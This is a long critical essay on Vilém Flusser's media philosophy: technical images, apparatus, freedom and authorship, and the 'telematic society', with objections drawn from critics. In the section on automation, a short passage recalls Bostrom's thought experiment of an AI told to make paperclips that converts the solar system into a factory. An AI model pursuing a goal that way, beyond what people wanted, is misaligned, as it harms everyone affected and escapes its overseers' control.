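# Vilém Flusser's Into the Universe of Technical Images

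## The book and its history of abstraction

Vilém Flusser's *Into the Universe of Technical Images* (2011) is the English translation of a work of media philosophy published in German in 1985. Its subject is the technical image, Flusser's term for any picture that an apparatus assembles from particles such as silver grains, electrons or bits. An apparatus, for him, is a device or institution that runs automatically and whose workings its users do not see, such as a camera, a computer or a broadcaster. Flusser thought technical images were replacing written texts as the carriers of the information a society lives by, and he wanted to know how people would live after that change.

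Flusser was born in 1920 and grew up in Prague among Jewish, Czech and German influences. He fled the Nazi occupation as a student in 1939 and was the only member of his family to survive the Holocaust, according to Michael Hanke's *The Communication and Media Theory of Vilém Flusser*. After a short stay in London, he spent 31 years in Brazil, where he taught philosophy in São Paulo. He returned to Europe in 1972 and died in a car accident in November 1991.

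The book extends *Towards a Philosophy of Photography* (1983), Flusser's short study of the camera, to television and computer graphics. An article in ZUM Magazine, a Brazilian photography journal, describes the earlier book's model as tending to dystopia and the later one's as closer to utopia. In a preface called "Warning" (pages 3 and 4), Flusser presents the book as mainly a critique of the present, although he sees two possible future societies, one programmed from a centre and one in which everybody makes images. He also tells readers to expect questions, "even when these questions occasionally dress themselves up as answers", which is a useful caution because he states nearly everything after it as flat assertion.

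### Five rungs and four gestures

By Flusser's dating, pictures carried what people most needed to know for about forty thousand years, and linear texts have done so for only the last four thousand. He reserves the word "history" for the second period because he thinks people did not experience the world as a process until they wrote in lines. Photographs and screens are now displacing texts, and on page 6 Flusser sets out to refute the idea that history was a detour and people are returning to the magic pictures they started from. He bases his argument on a ladder with five rungs. Each rung has one dimension fewer than the rung below it, and a bodily gesture takes people from one to the next.

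Animals and "primitive" people (the quotation marks are Flusser's) are at the bottom, immersed in a four-dimensional world of space and time. People end this immersion when they reach out a hand and hold part of their surroundings still, which makes it an object that they stand apart from and face. They are no longer inside the flow of events, but they gain a three-dimensional world of solid things that they can grasp and reshape, such as stone blades and carved figures.

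People take the second step of abstraction with their eyes. They see only surfaces, so they lose depth, but they take in a wider field than their hands can reach and see how things relate to one another. Such a view is private and lasts only a moment, which is why the painters at Lascaux fixed theirs on a cave wall, in symbols that other people could decipher. Flusser calls such pictures traditional images because a viewer can read one only by knowing the pictures that came before it. People can use these images to plan, as when a painted bull serves as a model for hunting bulls. They can also make a new kind of mistake, because they are now guided by how a thing appears and may miss the thing itself when they reach for it.

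Within a picture, each element gives meaning to the others and takes meaning from them. Flusser calls this circle magical, and he thinks that people who act on the world through pictures are practising magic. People break the circle when they use a finger to pick the elements out of the surface one at a time, count them and arrange them in a row, which forms a text. They lose the scene that the eye took in all at once, but they gain concepts, explanations, calculations and stories, and they can act without magic. Homer and the Bible belong to this rung.

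The last step, from lines to points, requires the lines to fall apart. Flusser compares the concepts in a text to beads, and the rules that order them, above all logic and mathematics, to the threads. The threads held while people believed they had found these rules in nature. On pages 9 and 10, he writes that people have recently noticed that the rules come from their own scientific texts and could have been otherwise, and that the beads scatter because of this loss of faith. On page 15 he gives a different reason for the scattering. People followed the rules into the core of matter and of their own minds, and found things there that do not obey them: particles that behave by chance, and thoughts, wishes and actions that theorists can break down into propositions, decisions and "actemes", the smallest units of behaviour.

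One of these reasons concerns people's confidence in rules and the other concerns findings in physics and psychology, but Flusser treats them as one. Neither shows that science has stopped working with rules. Physicists describe particles in equations of probability, and two pages later Flusser himself makes the calculation of probability the foundation of the new world. Perhaps the only thing lost is the expectation that every event has its place in a chain of causes, which is still a large change but a smaller one than the collapse of texts.

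After the collapse, only separate, zero-dimensional points remain, which people cannot grasp, see or pick out with their fingers but can still calculate. Flusser distinguishes calculating, which is breaking something into particles (the Latin *calculus* is a pebble), from computing, which is assembling particles into something new. One of his examples is his own typewriter (p. 24). He calculates when he breaks his thoughts into words and the words into letters, and the machine computes when it packs the letters into rows. Doing this with electrons or bits requires an apparatus with keys, so the gesture of the top rung is pressing keys with the fingertips. People have now given up the last dimension, and with it the thread that joined one event to the next, but they have gained a stock of possibilities from which they can put together things that never existed.

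Flusser calls the new condition posthistory, "for lack of a more positive designation". Hanke (2015), in *Pós-História e Pós-Modernidade*, dates his first use of the word to 1967 and distinguishes it from postmodernity, the term that the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard made famous in 1979. The idea of a world that reduces to empty points may be older still. An essay listed by Flusser Studies, a journal devoted to his work, connects it with his reading of Vedanta and Buddhism in the 1940s and 1950s, when he thought that Indian philosophy and modern natural science were converging. By 1985 he rejected the conclusion that it is wise to see through the veil of illusion, and on page 39 he recommends weaving the veil more closely.

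### Why a photograph is not a cave painting

Flusser argues that nobody can live among points, because there is only a void between them. He recalls on pages 15 and 16 that mathematicians met the same difficulty in the seventeenth century, when they invented the calculus to fill the intervals between infinitely small quantities. For them it was a problem of method, but he says it has become a question of life and death for people whose world and minds have dissolved into particles. He proposes technical images as an answer because they gather the particles onto surfaces, where people can see something again.

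The points never fully gather into a surface, because a surface contains infinitely many points and an apparatus can lay down only a finite number. A technical image is therefore a raster, a grid of dots with gaps between them, that looks like a surface when viewed from far enough away.

Flusser can therefore reject the idea that television returns people to the age of cave painting. The painter at Lascaux started from a solid animal and stepped back from it, giving up depth to gain an overview. A photographer or a computer operator starts from particles, the most abstract material there is, and works towards something that people can look at. Both produce flat pictures, but Flusser classifies images by whether their makers move away from the concrete or back towards it.

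Flusser's best case for the difference, on pages 33 to 35, begins with the wooden table at which he is writing. For a physicist, the table is a swarm of particles and mostly empty space. If his typewriter fell through it, that would be extremely improbable but not a miracle. He can forget all this and trust the table, because the people who made it did not need to know the physics either, which came afterwards.

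The evening before, he had watched Mozart's *Così fan tutte* on television. This too was a swarm of particles, in this case electrons leaving traces in the cathode ray tube behind an older television's screen. He cannot put the physics aside here as he did with the table, because scientists had to calculate how the particles behave before anyone could build a device that arranges them into singers. Theory follows practice with the table but comes first with the televised opera. Flusser concludes that it makes no sense to call the table's solidity an illusion, whereas he can fairly say that he "hallucinated" an opera. He does not mean this as a complaint, since a physicist who examined the screen closely enough would have seen only electron traces, which Flusser finds banal, while the superficial viewer saw *Così fan tutte*. For pictures like this, he wants to stop contrasting the real with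 the apparent and ask instead how concrete or abstract something is.

The comparison works well for television but less well for photography, which Flusser counts as the first technical image. Louis Daguerre's process became public in 1839, more than half a century before physicists identified the electron, so early photographers were not computing with particles in any sense they would have recognised. They relied on optics and chemistry, which Flusser could say is theory enough. A second difficulty is that the comparison depends on his choice of a wooden table. Chemists had to work out how to make nylon before anyone could wear it, but nobody would call nylon stockings a hallucination, so prior theory may be necessary for a technical image but cannot be what makes it an image.

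### Does the ladder hold?

Flusser raises the first doubt himself. He writes on page 7 that it would be "absurdly naive" to diagram cultural history with such a model, and that he only wants to draw attention to the steps between the levels. If that is all he wants, he is classifying media by the number of dimensions their makers have removed, and no archaeological find could count against the classification. But elsewhere he treats the model as history. On page 6 he calls it a model of cultural history. On page 11 he places the split between subject and object in East Africa two million years ago, and the first pictures in a cave in southwestern Europe. By page 15 he is using the model to announce that people are about to leave history behind, a claim that a classification cannot support without the chronology he disowned on page 7.

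This problem is worst on the bottom rung, where Flusser places "primitive" people together with animals, below the level at which anyone takes hold of an object. By his own definition, any people who make tools have left that level, so it is hard to think of a human group that could occupy it. On page 13 he discusses "so-called prehistoric cultures in the present," using the African mask and the Indian textile as examples, and claims that a mask has failed to the extent that it is original. He cites no carver or weaver. His ladder places a carver working in 1985 among the ancestors of the man watching Mozart on television, although the two were contemporaries.

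In his introduction to the English edition, Mark Poster points out that Flusser's account implies that societies without writing are societies without history. He notes that since the later twentieth century historians have become more willing to work from oral reports and material objects. He does not treat this as an objection to Flusser, whose claim is about how people experience time, not what records they leave. This defence is fair, but it leaves Flusser making a claim about the inner life of people who left no written evidence of it.

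The best-known objection to Flusser's history concerns the stage of linear texts. In a 2001 essay that Poster quotes, the German media theorist Friedrich Kittler complains that Flusser and the Canadian theorist Marshall McLuhan oppose writing to images merely because writing has one dimension and images have two. Kittler points out that the books people use most, once the Bible and by his time more likely the telephone book, are not read in lines at all. Poster answers that this is a useful warning against overgeneralizing, but that Kittler fails to engage with the real issue of how media differ and how those differences affect a culture. He also finds the objection odd coming from Kittler, who himself divides history into epochs according to their "discourse networks". N. Katherine Hayles, in her *Foreword for Communicology*, suggests that Kittler may have played Flusser down because Flusser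 put the technology of print second in his explanations, while Kittler put it first.

None of this answers the example of the telephone book. A better defence would distinguish the order of the signs from the order in which people read a book. Someone who opens the Bible at random still has to read the verse word by word, which is enough to keep texts on a rung of their own, but it does not support Flusser's further claim about time. In another passage that Poster quotes, Flusser writes that linear codes "demand progressive reception", and he derives from this the whole modern sense of time as a stream that runs one way. Reading could produce that sense of time only if people actually read from beginning to end, and readers of the two very influential books Kittler names mostly did not read them that way.

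In *Can We Think Computation in Images or Numbers?*, Katerina Krtilova criticises the last step in Flusser's history of abstraction, the step into zero dimensions. Krtilova argues that this step is first of all a matter of thinking in numbers, yet Flusser turns to pictures when he looks for the consciousness that goes with it. Computers can work without pictures. They analyse images used in surgery or warfare as sets of data that nobody looks at, and sensors measure temperature without displaying anything. Flusser's remarks about the void amount to a reply that people need surfaces even if machines do not. This explains why people would want technical images, but it does not show that images are the main thing to come out of a world of computed points. The spread of computing that never reaches a screen makes that claim harder to believe now than it was in 1985.

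Poster himself raises the most fundamental doubt. He finds Flusser "perhaps least convincing" on the contrast the ladder is meant to establish, between prehistoric pictures and photographs. Flusser says that cave paintings imitate things while photographs are models projected onto the world. Poster objects that cave paintings could also be called models, and that photographs could also be said to imitate things, at least until digital technology arrived; people in the nineteenth century largely took them for direct traces of whatever had stood before the lens. Flusser's own text supports the first point. Discussing cave pictures on page 11, he writes, "Images are intended to serve as models for actions". If both kinds of picture are models, they can differ only in how people make them, so Poster recommends comparing the two techniques more closely.

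### The word "technoimage"

Flusser had not always put the difference there. His earlier writings use the term "technoimage". In *Reversing the vectors of meaning*, Daniel Irrgang traces the concept to Flusser's encounters with information theory in the 1960s and video art in the 1970s, and finds it explicit by 1977 at the latest. The main early text is "Umbruch der menschlichen Beziehungen" (roughly, "mutations in human relations"), a manuscript Flusser began in 1977 that was published only after his death. There a technoimage is any picture that means a concept rather than a scene. How it was produced hardly matters, and Flusser's examples include blueprints, statistical curves and the diagrams he drew by hand for the manuscript.

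Flusser's *Synopsis for Communicology*, written for the English version of the same project, uses "technical images" instead of "technoimages" but keeps the same test. It lists road maps alongside photographs and films, and describes them as differing from traditional images less in how people make them than in what they mean. Hayles warns against reading the later emphasis back into this work, where a photograph counts as a technical image because it is based on a theory of optics and chemistry, and the camera is secondary.

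By 1985 Flusser required a technical image to be made by an apparatus, so the road map no longer qualified unless a machine had computed it. Irrgang considers this change "somewhat problematic". He reproduces a pencil sketch of the DNA double helix, probably by Francis Crick in 1953, which shows a hypothesis about how the molecule fits together rather than a scene anyone had observed. The sketch clearly pictures a concept, but under the definition in *Into the Universe of Technical Images* it is not a technical image, because it was drawn by hand. Flusser also had trouble finding examples for the newer definition. When the Swiss writer Felix Philipp Ingold pressed him about pictures that show concepts, he replied that he was quite unable to imagine one, although he knew the computer images of fractal equations.

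## Who makes a technical image: envisioners and functionaries

Because the definition of a technical image includes an apparatus, it is hard to say what the apparatus's operator contributes. Flusser approaches this problem by discussing a photograph of a house and a computer picture of an aeroplane that nobody has built yet (pp. 41–50). He thinks that technical images of any kind cannot be sorted into depictions and models, although most people would say that the photograph depicts something and the computer picture is a model for something.

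### The house and the aeroplane

Flusser tries to state the difference between a photograph of a house and a computer image of an unbuilt aeroplane in three ways, and says that each fails. The first is that the house is real and the aeroplane only possible. The second is that the photographer discovered the house, while the computer operator invented the aeroplane. The third is that the house caused its picture, while the aeroplane will result from its picture. Flusser accepts that the house and the aeroplane exist in different ways. But the makers of the two pictures go through the same steps, so he does not accept that the pictures differ too.

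A photographer begins with an idea of how houses look. His camera works with concepts such as perspective and shutter speed, and he presses a button to make it carry out the calculation. A computer operator begins with an idea of how an aeroplane might look, and his concepts are aerodynamic equations and production costs. Flusser concludes that both pictures are models, and that even the photographer shows the house "as it should be". He adds that both could equally be called depictions, since each shows what its maker had in mind.

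Flusser calls both pictures "projections". He compares traditional images to mirrors. A painter who put a bull or the Emperor Franz Joseph on a wall assumed that the subject already had a meaning, which the picture brought out. On the top rung of Flusser's ladder, the world has dissolved into meaningless points, so people have to project meaning outwards, as a lighthouse projects its beam. A photograph of a house still looks like a mirror, which Flusser attributes to its program (p. 49).

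Flusser therefore wants critics to ask what purpose a technical image serves rather than what it shows, starting "from the bow from which the arrow was shot". A critic looking at a hotel brochure would ask why brochures show empty pools and what they train their readers to want, rather than whether the pool is really so blue. This is good advice for brochures, but Flusser extends it to the news. He thinks true and false no longer apply to such pictures, so he dismisses the question of whether a politician on television might be an actor imitating the real one, though a voter would have good reason to ask it.

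The obvious objection is that the house helped to make the photograph. Light from its walls passed through the lens and changed the film, so if the owner bricks up a window, the next photograph will show bricks. An unbuilt aeroplane cannot affect its picture in this way. Artdoc's *Can digital photos truthfully show reality?* quotes the American critic Susan Sontag, who called a photograph "something directly stencilled off the real, like a footprint or a death mask". Kerinska's *The Destiny of the Technical Image* cites the French theorist Edmond Couchot, who uses this link to distinguish the two kinds of picture that Flusser groups together. In an analogue photograph each point corresponds to a point on a real object, whereas a pixel in a computer-generated picture corresponds only to a calculation.

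In one sentence on page 43, Flusser writes that the house has not caused the photograph in the way that a dog's paw may leave a print in snow, and he doubts whether it makes sense to speak of causes at all in a world of particles. But doubting causality in general would also rule out saying that the paw caused the print. His claim also differs from what he wrote on page 35, where a photograph shows a chemist how particular silver molecules reacted to particular photons, and he calls this an objective depiction. If film reliably records photons that came from the house, the photograph records something about the house, however much the lens and the photographer's taste have added.

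Jones (2026), writing about how art schools teach photography, argues that under Flusser's definition a photograph can only be "metaphorically about the thing it represents". This claim is hard to reconcile with a speed camera's picture of a number plate, which leads the police to one particular car.

Newer cameras make the case less clear. According to *The Non-Deterministic Apparatus, From Index To Icon*, an essay in Flusser Studies, a picture of the moon taken with a recent Samsung Galaxy phone contains details that were never optically present. This supports Flusser, because the picture looks like a faithful record and only people who know something about the phone's program can tell that it is not. But to say what is wrong with it, they must separate the details that arrived as light from those the software supplied, a distinction Flusser wanted to give up. The essay keeps this distinction,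 contrasting the trace of a past moment, which the French critic Roland Barthes called "that-has-been", with a statistical "this-could-be". It seems that we should still ask how far a picture depends on its object, and that reading the program is a good way to find out.

### Improbable pictures and accelerated chance

Critics can sort technical images by how surprising they are, even if they cannot sort them into true and false. Flusser calls another photograph of the cathedral in Florence redundant, because he has seen so many that a new one means almost nothing to him. He calls a computer picture of a four-dimensional cube informative, because it may be unlike anything he has seen before.

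This rests on Flusser's definition of information as an improbable situation, which is more informative the more improbable it is (p. 17). He takes the idea from information theory, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948. In that theory, an event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and a one-in-a-thousand event carries about ten. Flusser does not give the formula, but his argument depends on the fact that its result changes with the expectations that *p* measures.

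By the second law of thermodynamics, particles tend to spread ever more evenly until all form disappears. Galaxies, living cells and brains are improbable exceptions that arose by accident. People create such exceptions on purpose, and they invented apparatuses to help them. Flusser estimates that a photograph would take billions of years to form without a camera. Judged by how likely it is to arise in nature, any photograph is therefore extremely informative. It is less informative to viewers, who know that cameras exist and have a fair idea of what they produce. Flusser says that anyone who watches television can more or less predict the next few weeks of programmes.

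Flusser says the apparatus contains a contradiction, because engineers build it to produce improbable things and thereby make them probable. The formula removes the contradiction, because the same picture has a different probability in a world of loose particles than in a world with cameras. A practical problem remains, because people soon stop being surprised by a device that reliably produces surprising things.

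Most people think of an automatic machine as one that follows fixed steps, but Flusser thinks of dice. On page 73 he argues that particles combine by themselves and that every possible combination will turn up eventually, including the ones people want. Waiting for those would take far too long. An engineer therefore has to decide which combination she wants, build an apparatus that runs through chance events much faster than nature does, and instruct it to stop when the right one appears. Flusser finds a forerunner of this idea in the Greek atomist Democritus, whom he credits with the swerve, an atom's accidental departure from its path. (The swerve actually belongs to Epicurus, a later atomist.)

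The definition fits a computer that guesses passwords until one works. It fits a camera less well, because light determines which grains of silver darken; the camera doesn't try random arrangements of grains until one forms a picture. For the definition to apply to a camera, chance has to mean whatever happens to pass in front of the lens.

On page 19 Flusser says the danger of automation is that an apparatus reaches the result people wanted and then carries on to results they did not want. His example is thermonuclear weapons. Automation had given people a new kind of freedom, in which they could tell an apparatus what to produce and halt it in time. But apparatuses became too fast for anyone to halt in time, and a program now "rolls on until every coincidence has been realized", including those that people explicitly wanted to avoid.

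Richard Woodall, in Real Life's *Telematic Society*, compares Flusser's earlier account of photography with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an artificial intelligence that is told to make paperclips and turns the solar system into a paperclip factory. Both machines are indifferent to human interests, but Bostrom's does too much of what somebody asked for, while Flusser's apparatus also does things that nobody asked for.

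### The photographer and the satellite

Flusser calls someone an "envisioner" if they still try to make the apparatus stop where a human being wants it to. On page 20 he compares a photographer with a fully automatic camera on a satellite. The difference at first appears to be that chance trips the satellite's shutter, while the photographer waits for a view that matches his intention. But "the photographer can only desire what the apparatus can do", so Flusser concludes that the picture is predictable and that even the photographer's intention is a function of the apparatus. He nevertheless says that one can clearly tell the photographer from the satellite, because a human intention is working against the apparatus from inside it.

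He gives no argument for this, and he had already wavered over it in *Towards a Philosophy of Photography*. Fleurmach's *Imagination has turned into hallucination* quotes a passage about experimental photographers who try to put into the picture something "that is not in its program". But Martinisi's *The Relationship between Vilém Flusser and Günther Anders* quotes another line from the same period, in which Flusser claims that photographers act only within the camera's program even when they think they are opposing it. Polona Tratnik asks what role an artist has left if the operator and the apparatus have merged into one unit.

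By page 37 of the 1985 book, Flusser has settled on a more modest claim, that envisioners coax an apparatus into making something improbable *within* its program. This version is better because it avoids a slip on page 20, where he goes from saying that a picture is in the program to calling it predictable. Every legal game of chess is within the rules, but nobody can predict how the next one will go. Woodall lists distance, angle, shutter speed, focal length and colour among the things a photographer can vary. With only ten settings for each of these five, there are 100,000 ways to photograph one house, and most people use very few of them.

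An envisioner can look among the others, but Woodall points out that such a victory does not last. Once people had discovered the selfie, it became one more thing everybody does with a camera.

The distinction between envisioning and merely operating a camera still holds, but as a matter of degree. Envisioning requires both improbability and intention. A satellite might catch something astonishing by luck, without intending to, while a tourist in Florence may intend to photograph the cathedral and come home with the usual picture. The intention need not be at work when the shutter opens. On page 120 Flusser mentions *Transformance* (1983), a book by the photographer Andreas Müller-Pohle, as an example of leaving the making of pictures to the blind camera and concentrating on which ones to accept. Müller-Pohle's camera works rather like the satellite's, but he chooses among the pictures with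 intention.

### Four typists and one page

Nobody can see an intention by looking at the finished product. Flusser addresses this difficulty on pages 25 to 28 by imagining four typists who produce the same page, letter for letter. He himself writes the page at his typewriter. A chimpanzee hits keys at random. A word processor, by which he means a machine that generates text from a program, makes weighted choices among the keys. A stenographer copies what is in front of him. Flusser says the example is about human and artificial intelligence, and he calls the chimpanzee an "extremely primitive" case of the artificial kind.

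Flusser considers the possibility that he is simply quicker than the chimpanzee. He thinks the chimpanzee might need a few million years to type the same text, and that it would be sobering if human freedom came down to saving time. His estimate is much too low. With 45 keys, the chance of hitting a given sequence of twenty characters is about one in 10³³. At ten keystrokes a second, a chimpanzee would need on average more than three trillion trillion years to produce those twenty characters, and a page has a couple of thousand. Being faster by that margin is less sobering than Flusser suggests, but it does not establish that he is free, because the word processor is fast as well.

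Flusser next tries ranking the typists by how strictly rules limit them. The chimpanzee is the freest writer because it may press any key, the word processor comes second, and the stenographer comes last. Flusser cannot say where he belongs in this ranking, or whether anyone could tell from the text. The question makes him uncomfortable because it makes human freedom look like a matter of how strict the rules are.

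Flusser rejects the idea that the free person is the inventor of the typewriter, who chose the letters, numerals and signs from which everyone else has to select. He finds it absurd to hold the inventor responsible for his book. He also argues that the search for a programmer would never end. Chance and genetic information produced the author and the chimpanzee just as an inventor produced the typewriter, so anyone who looks for a programmer behind the keys must look for another behind the inventor, and finally for a superhuman one behind the world.

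The example of the book is convincing, but the regress argument proves too much. If the inventor isn't responsible for the keyboard because it had earlier causes, then the author isn't responsible for the page either. People can blame an engineer for a key that jams without first finding an original programmer.

Having ruled out speed, rules and the programmer, Flusser falls back on experience. He admits that other typists could produce his page, but he still experiences his writing as so free that he would rather give up his life than his typewriter. He undermines this argument on page 91, where he describes an experimenter who sends an impulse into a person's brain through an electrode. The person counts to ten, as the experimenter predicted, and insists on having freely decided to do so. If people can be wrong about whether they chose freely to count, Flusser could be wrong about whether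 he types freely.

Flusser returns to the problem of freedom on page 105 and admits that he has so far found only a diluted or a subjective freedom. He then looks for a difference in direction between nature, where decay is the rule and new information appears by error, and culture, where people seek new information and forgetting is accidental. His example on page 111 is the story of Newton's apple, which he allows may not be true. Apples fall all the time, but Newton saw in one a way to join Galileo's mechanics to Kepler's astronomy. On this view, a free person is someone who can turn an accident into information by seeing what it is good for.

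Flusser relies on his feelings to distinguish an author from a chimpanzee that types the same page, but he could have given a better answer by considering what each would do next. The author would stop, whereas the chimpanzee would carry on typing because it could not recognize the page as worth keeping. A word processor instructed to stop at that page would also stop, but only because somebody had wanted the page beforehand, which makes it harder to leave the programmer out of an account of who made it.

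### The president's button

Flusser also leaves programmers out of his account of power. He uses "functionary" for anyone who presses an apparatus's keys as its program prescribes, and his examples on page 71 include typists, photographers, bank directors, generals and presidents of the United States. Since photographers can also be envisioners, a person's job does not determine whether they are a functionary or an envisioner.

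Flusser's main case is the American president. A video image appears on the president's terminal, as the program requires, and shows Russian missiles over Alaska. The president presses the button the program prescribes for this event, and cities burn. He pressed it because the video operator had pressed a button, and the operator may have been reacting to one that the Soviet general secretary pressed. Flusser finds no point in this circular chain where anybody simply decides. The president therefore doesn't rank above the bank director, whose button only sets industries competing, or the video operator, who merely calls up pictures, even though his own button has far graver effects.

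Flusser therefore thinks that critics who look for "dark men behind the scenes" are wasting their time, and he compares the centre of society to an onion with nothing inside. The people who seem to be in charge are no better informed than these critics. When a French president said on television that the country's nuclear strike force was entirely at his disposal, Flusser found the illusion almost touching. He thinks it makes no difference whether the president is Mitterrand, Giscard or "Dupont", since any of them would press the red button when the program required it. People wrote the first programs, but later programs grew out of earlier ones, until a man "gives an apparatus instructions that the apparatus has instructed him to give".

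An incident two years before the book appeared counts against this. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and reported a malfunction. Flusser could not have known of the incident, which became public only after the Cold War, but it suggests that who is at the terminal can matter a great deal. Flusser's later claim that people keep a right of veto fits Petrov better than his description of the president does.

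The more common objection is that Flusser absolves the people who own and design apparatuses. Woodall notes that Flusser criticized the Frankfurt School, a group of Marxist social theorists, for seeking a secret power behind society when the programming runs by itself. Woodall agrees that much of it does, but he attributes this to capitalism, where the pursuit of profit has its own feedback loop, and he thinks Flusser's theory cannot explain how economies and technologies shape each other. Strauss (2020), in *Flusser's Belief*, similarly argues that Flusser "vastly underestimated" how persistently people seek control. Strauss also reports that in the 1983 book power belongs to those who control the programs, so Flusser's earlier theory did include such people. Okudan, in *Climbing Out of the Abyss*, quotes the media theorist Baruch Gottlieb's remark that "design is not neutral" and adds that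 designers' decisions always involve choosing whom the resulting value will serve.

Flusser's account of the functionary raises the same problem about guilt. Martinisi quotes Flusser describing Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps, as "a machine in human form". Flusser had lost his family to the Holocaust and did not mean this as an excuse. But a machine cannot be guilty, and the Jerusalem court that convicted Eichmann in 1961 had to treat him as a man who could have acted otherwise.

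The objection is strongest when one compares the chapter on the president with the one on the house and the aeroplane. On page 49 Flusser tells critics to analyse the intention behind a technical image, which he locates where the apparatus and the envisioner meet. *Technical Image*, a reference entry on the term, likewise treats the relation between intention and programming as one of his two main approaches to such images. Twenty pages later he tells critics that there is nobody behind the program to find. He could reply that the intentions have faded as programs became independent, but on page 74 he concedes that they have not completely disappeared. He calls the differences between programs "one last echo of the original intention". If so, the designers' choices still made a difference in 1985, and critics had a reason to ask who had made them.

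## A society organized around automated images

Flusser describes a Brazilian scientist who despises football but is gripped by a televised match in Tokyo between a Brazilian club and a German one (pp. 54–55). This was almost certainly the Intercontinental Cup of December 1983, in which Grêmio beat Hamburg. The scientist tries to detach himself by calculating the length of the players' shadows from the difference between a summer night in Brazil and a winter day in Japan, but he fails because the programme has stirred up a patriotism and a rowdiness he thought he had buried long ago. At first he supposes he caught his excitement from the players, but then he decides the players are excited because they know people like him are watching. Flusser concludes that they are playing for the television picture more than for the match.

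Flusser calls the relation between images and their viewers a feedback loop. Viewers' reactions change the pictures, which in turn change what viewers want. Broadcasters and politicians learn about these reactions from market research, demography and elections. He also gives the example of a cinema where the film begins to jump. Plato's prisoners, who spent their lives watching shadows in a cave, would have welcomed the fault as a step towards release. The cinema audience turn round and glare at the projector because they have "paid to be betrayed".

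The football match is not quite a loop, because the scientist's excitement never reaches the players in Tokyo. They respond to the audience they expect, and would know they were on television whether or not he had switched on. The loop closes only later, when broadcasters count the viewers and decide what to pay for the next match. Flusser's claim holds up well in this slower form, which also explains why a reluctant viewer strengthens the loop as much as a keen one.

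### When history runs out

Broadcasters who only repeated what viewers already liked would soon have nothing new to show. They need material from outside this loop, so Flusser says that images "feed on history". But people start to arrange events for the camera. They hold demonstrations to have them photographed and plan weddings around the pictures. The moon landing had a place in the television schedule. Flusser thinks that people who act this way are no longer trying to change the world, and that history is turning into theatre.

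He expects the past to run out too, because it is finite. His example is the battle of the Teutoburg Forest in AD 9, when Germanic tribesmen destroyed three Roman legions under Varus. A broadcaster with video could have replayed the battle every evening, and synthesized images could have made it go differently each time. Once the makers of images have used up all such material, the loop closes and society sinks into boredom. Flusser gives this end of history "a probability bordering on certainty" (p. 59). Researchers have since tested his prediction in a small way on AI image generators.

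The argument has two weak points. First, an event staged for the camera can still have other results. The first astronauts on the moon brought back more than twenty kilograms of rock, and a demonstration can bring down a government. Second, Flusser's Teutoburg example counts against his argument. If a computer can give one battle a new ending every evening, a finite past can supply a practically endless number of pictures. Flusser writes on page 110 that sources of information, unlike raw materials, "spring eternal". Boredom would then have to come from makers who keep choosing what viewers already like, and whether they do so depends on who is connected to whom.

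### Two ways to wire a society

Flusser calls the centres that broadcast images "senders" and the people the images reach "receivers". Channels spread out from each sender like rays, and each channel ends at a single, isolated receiver. Receivers can answer only as statistics in a survey, and they cannot reach one another. Flusser describes young Californians who sit at computer terminals with their backs to each other. They identify with no family, nation or class, but he considers them thoroughly socialized because they all depend on the same senders (pp. 63–64).

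Flusser calls this society fascist, "not for any ideological reason but for technical reasons" (p. 61), because images radiate from its centre in bundles, and the Latin for "bundles" is *fasces*. The pun is shaky because Roman *fasces* were rods tied tightly together, which is why Mussolini's party used them as an emblem of unity, whereas Flusser's rays spread apart. The label would also fit a public broadcaster in a democracy, whose viewers can buy a rival newspaper and vote out the government. His point about how people are connected is stronger than the label. If everyone receives messages from the centre and nobody receives them from their neighbours, whoever controls the centre can easily make people conform.

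Flusser distinguishes discourse, which passes on existing information, from dialogue, in which people produce new information by exchange. A society needs both (p. 83). In the Enlightenment, learned circles produced a great deal of new information that never reached most people. In the late Middle Ages, the Church reached everyone but allowed so little dialogue that society risked running out of new information. Flusser finds the television age closer to the Middle Ages, except that even dissent now helps improve the broadcast. Priests condemned unwelcome ideas as heresy, and those ideas survived underground, whereas broadcasters discover them in market surveys and adjust their programmes.

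Flusser's remedy is to run threads from person to person across the bundles. Engineers already had cables, videophones and video conferencing, so he sees no great technical obstacle. But receivers like things as they are. Dialogue would require them to collect their thoughts and face other people, and the pictures spare them the effort (p. 65). At *Electra*, an exhibition in Paris, he watched visitors make pictures on computers and send them to each other, and he heard only "empty chatter" (p. 81). He also thinks time is short, because people can take back control only while society as a whole is a match for all the apparatuses together. He thinks it probably still is, but these "exceptionally fast idiots" already beat any single brain for speed and memory (p. 76).

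One of Flusser's own examples suggests that people wanted to talk to each other more than he believed. Minitel was a French network of terminals that the telephone company introduced in the early 1980s, largely so that customers could look up numbers. Flusser dismisses what people did with it in Strasbourg as "pornographic babble". In a note, the English translator, Nancy Ann Roth, explains that a programmer there had adapted the help commands so that users could send each other messages, and that use of the system then rose dramatically (p. 180). Flusser could reply that sexual chatter produces nothing new and so isn't dialogue. But these users don't seem to have wanted to be scattered, since they took up messaging once it was available.

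It is less certain that rewiring would end the senders' power. Flusser expects the centres to "collapse of their own accord" once people use their gadgets for real conversation (p. 86), although he had warned that threads installed by governments and companies would go on serving their owners. In his contribution to *We can no longer philosophize in text as we had before*, by Richtmeyer, Moralesová and colleagues, Baruch Gottlieb argues that powerful people use any new technology first of all to keep their privileges, which is a reason to take Flusser's warning more seriously than his hope.

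### Authors and memories

Flusser calls the rewired society "telematic", from telecommunication and informatics. Everyone in it would receive images, alter them and send them on. In his view, all new information is a recombination of old information. One person could do the recombining alone as long as a single memory could hold enough of what was known. There is now far too much information for that, and machines combine it faster, so he thinks the single author is obsolete (p. 99). Copying machines also make the people around an author unnecessary, such as publishers who pass works on and masters who vouch for their accuracy.

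Flusser uses chess to show why anyone would collaborate without getting the credit (pp. 100–101). A person who plays both sides of the board may reach interesting positions, but when a second player joins, it becomes clear how limited that game was. By the rules, one player wins what the other loses. But when an unexpected position comes up, both may care more about exploring it than about winning, and both gain something new. This explains well why people collaborate, but it does not show that authorship has become impossible, since people who compose chess problems often work alone and sign their work.

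Flusser describes the telematic society as a net whose knots are human and artificial intelligences that store information, combine it and send it on (p. 115). He foresees an "unpleasant choice" between making artificial intelligences more human and making people more like apparatuses, but suggests that the choice may only look real from outside. People in the net won't be able to separate the human part of an image from the artificial part, just as one can hardly separate the photographer's part from the camera's (p. 113).

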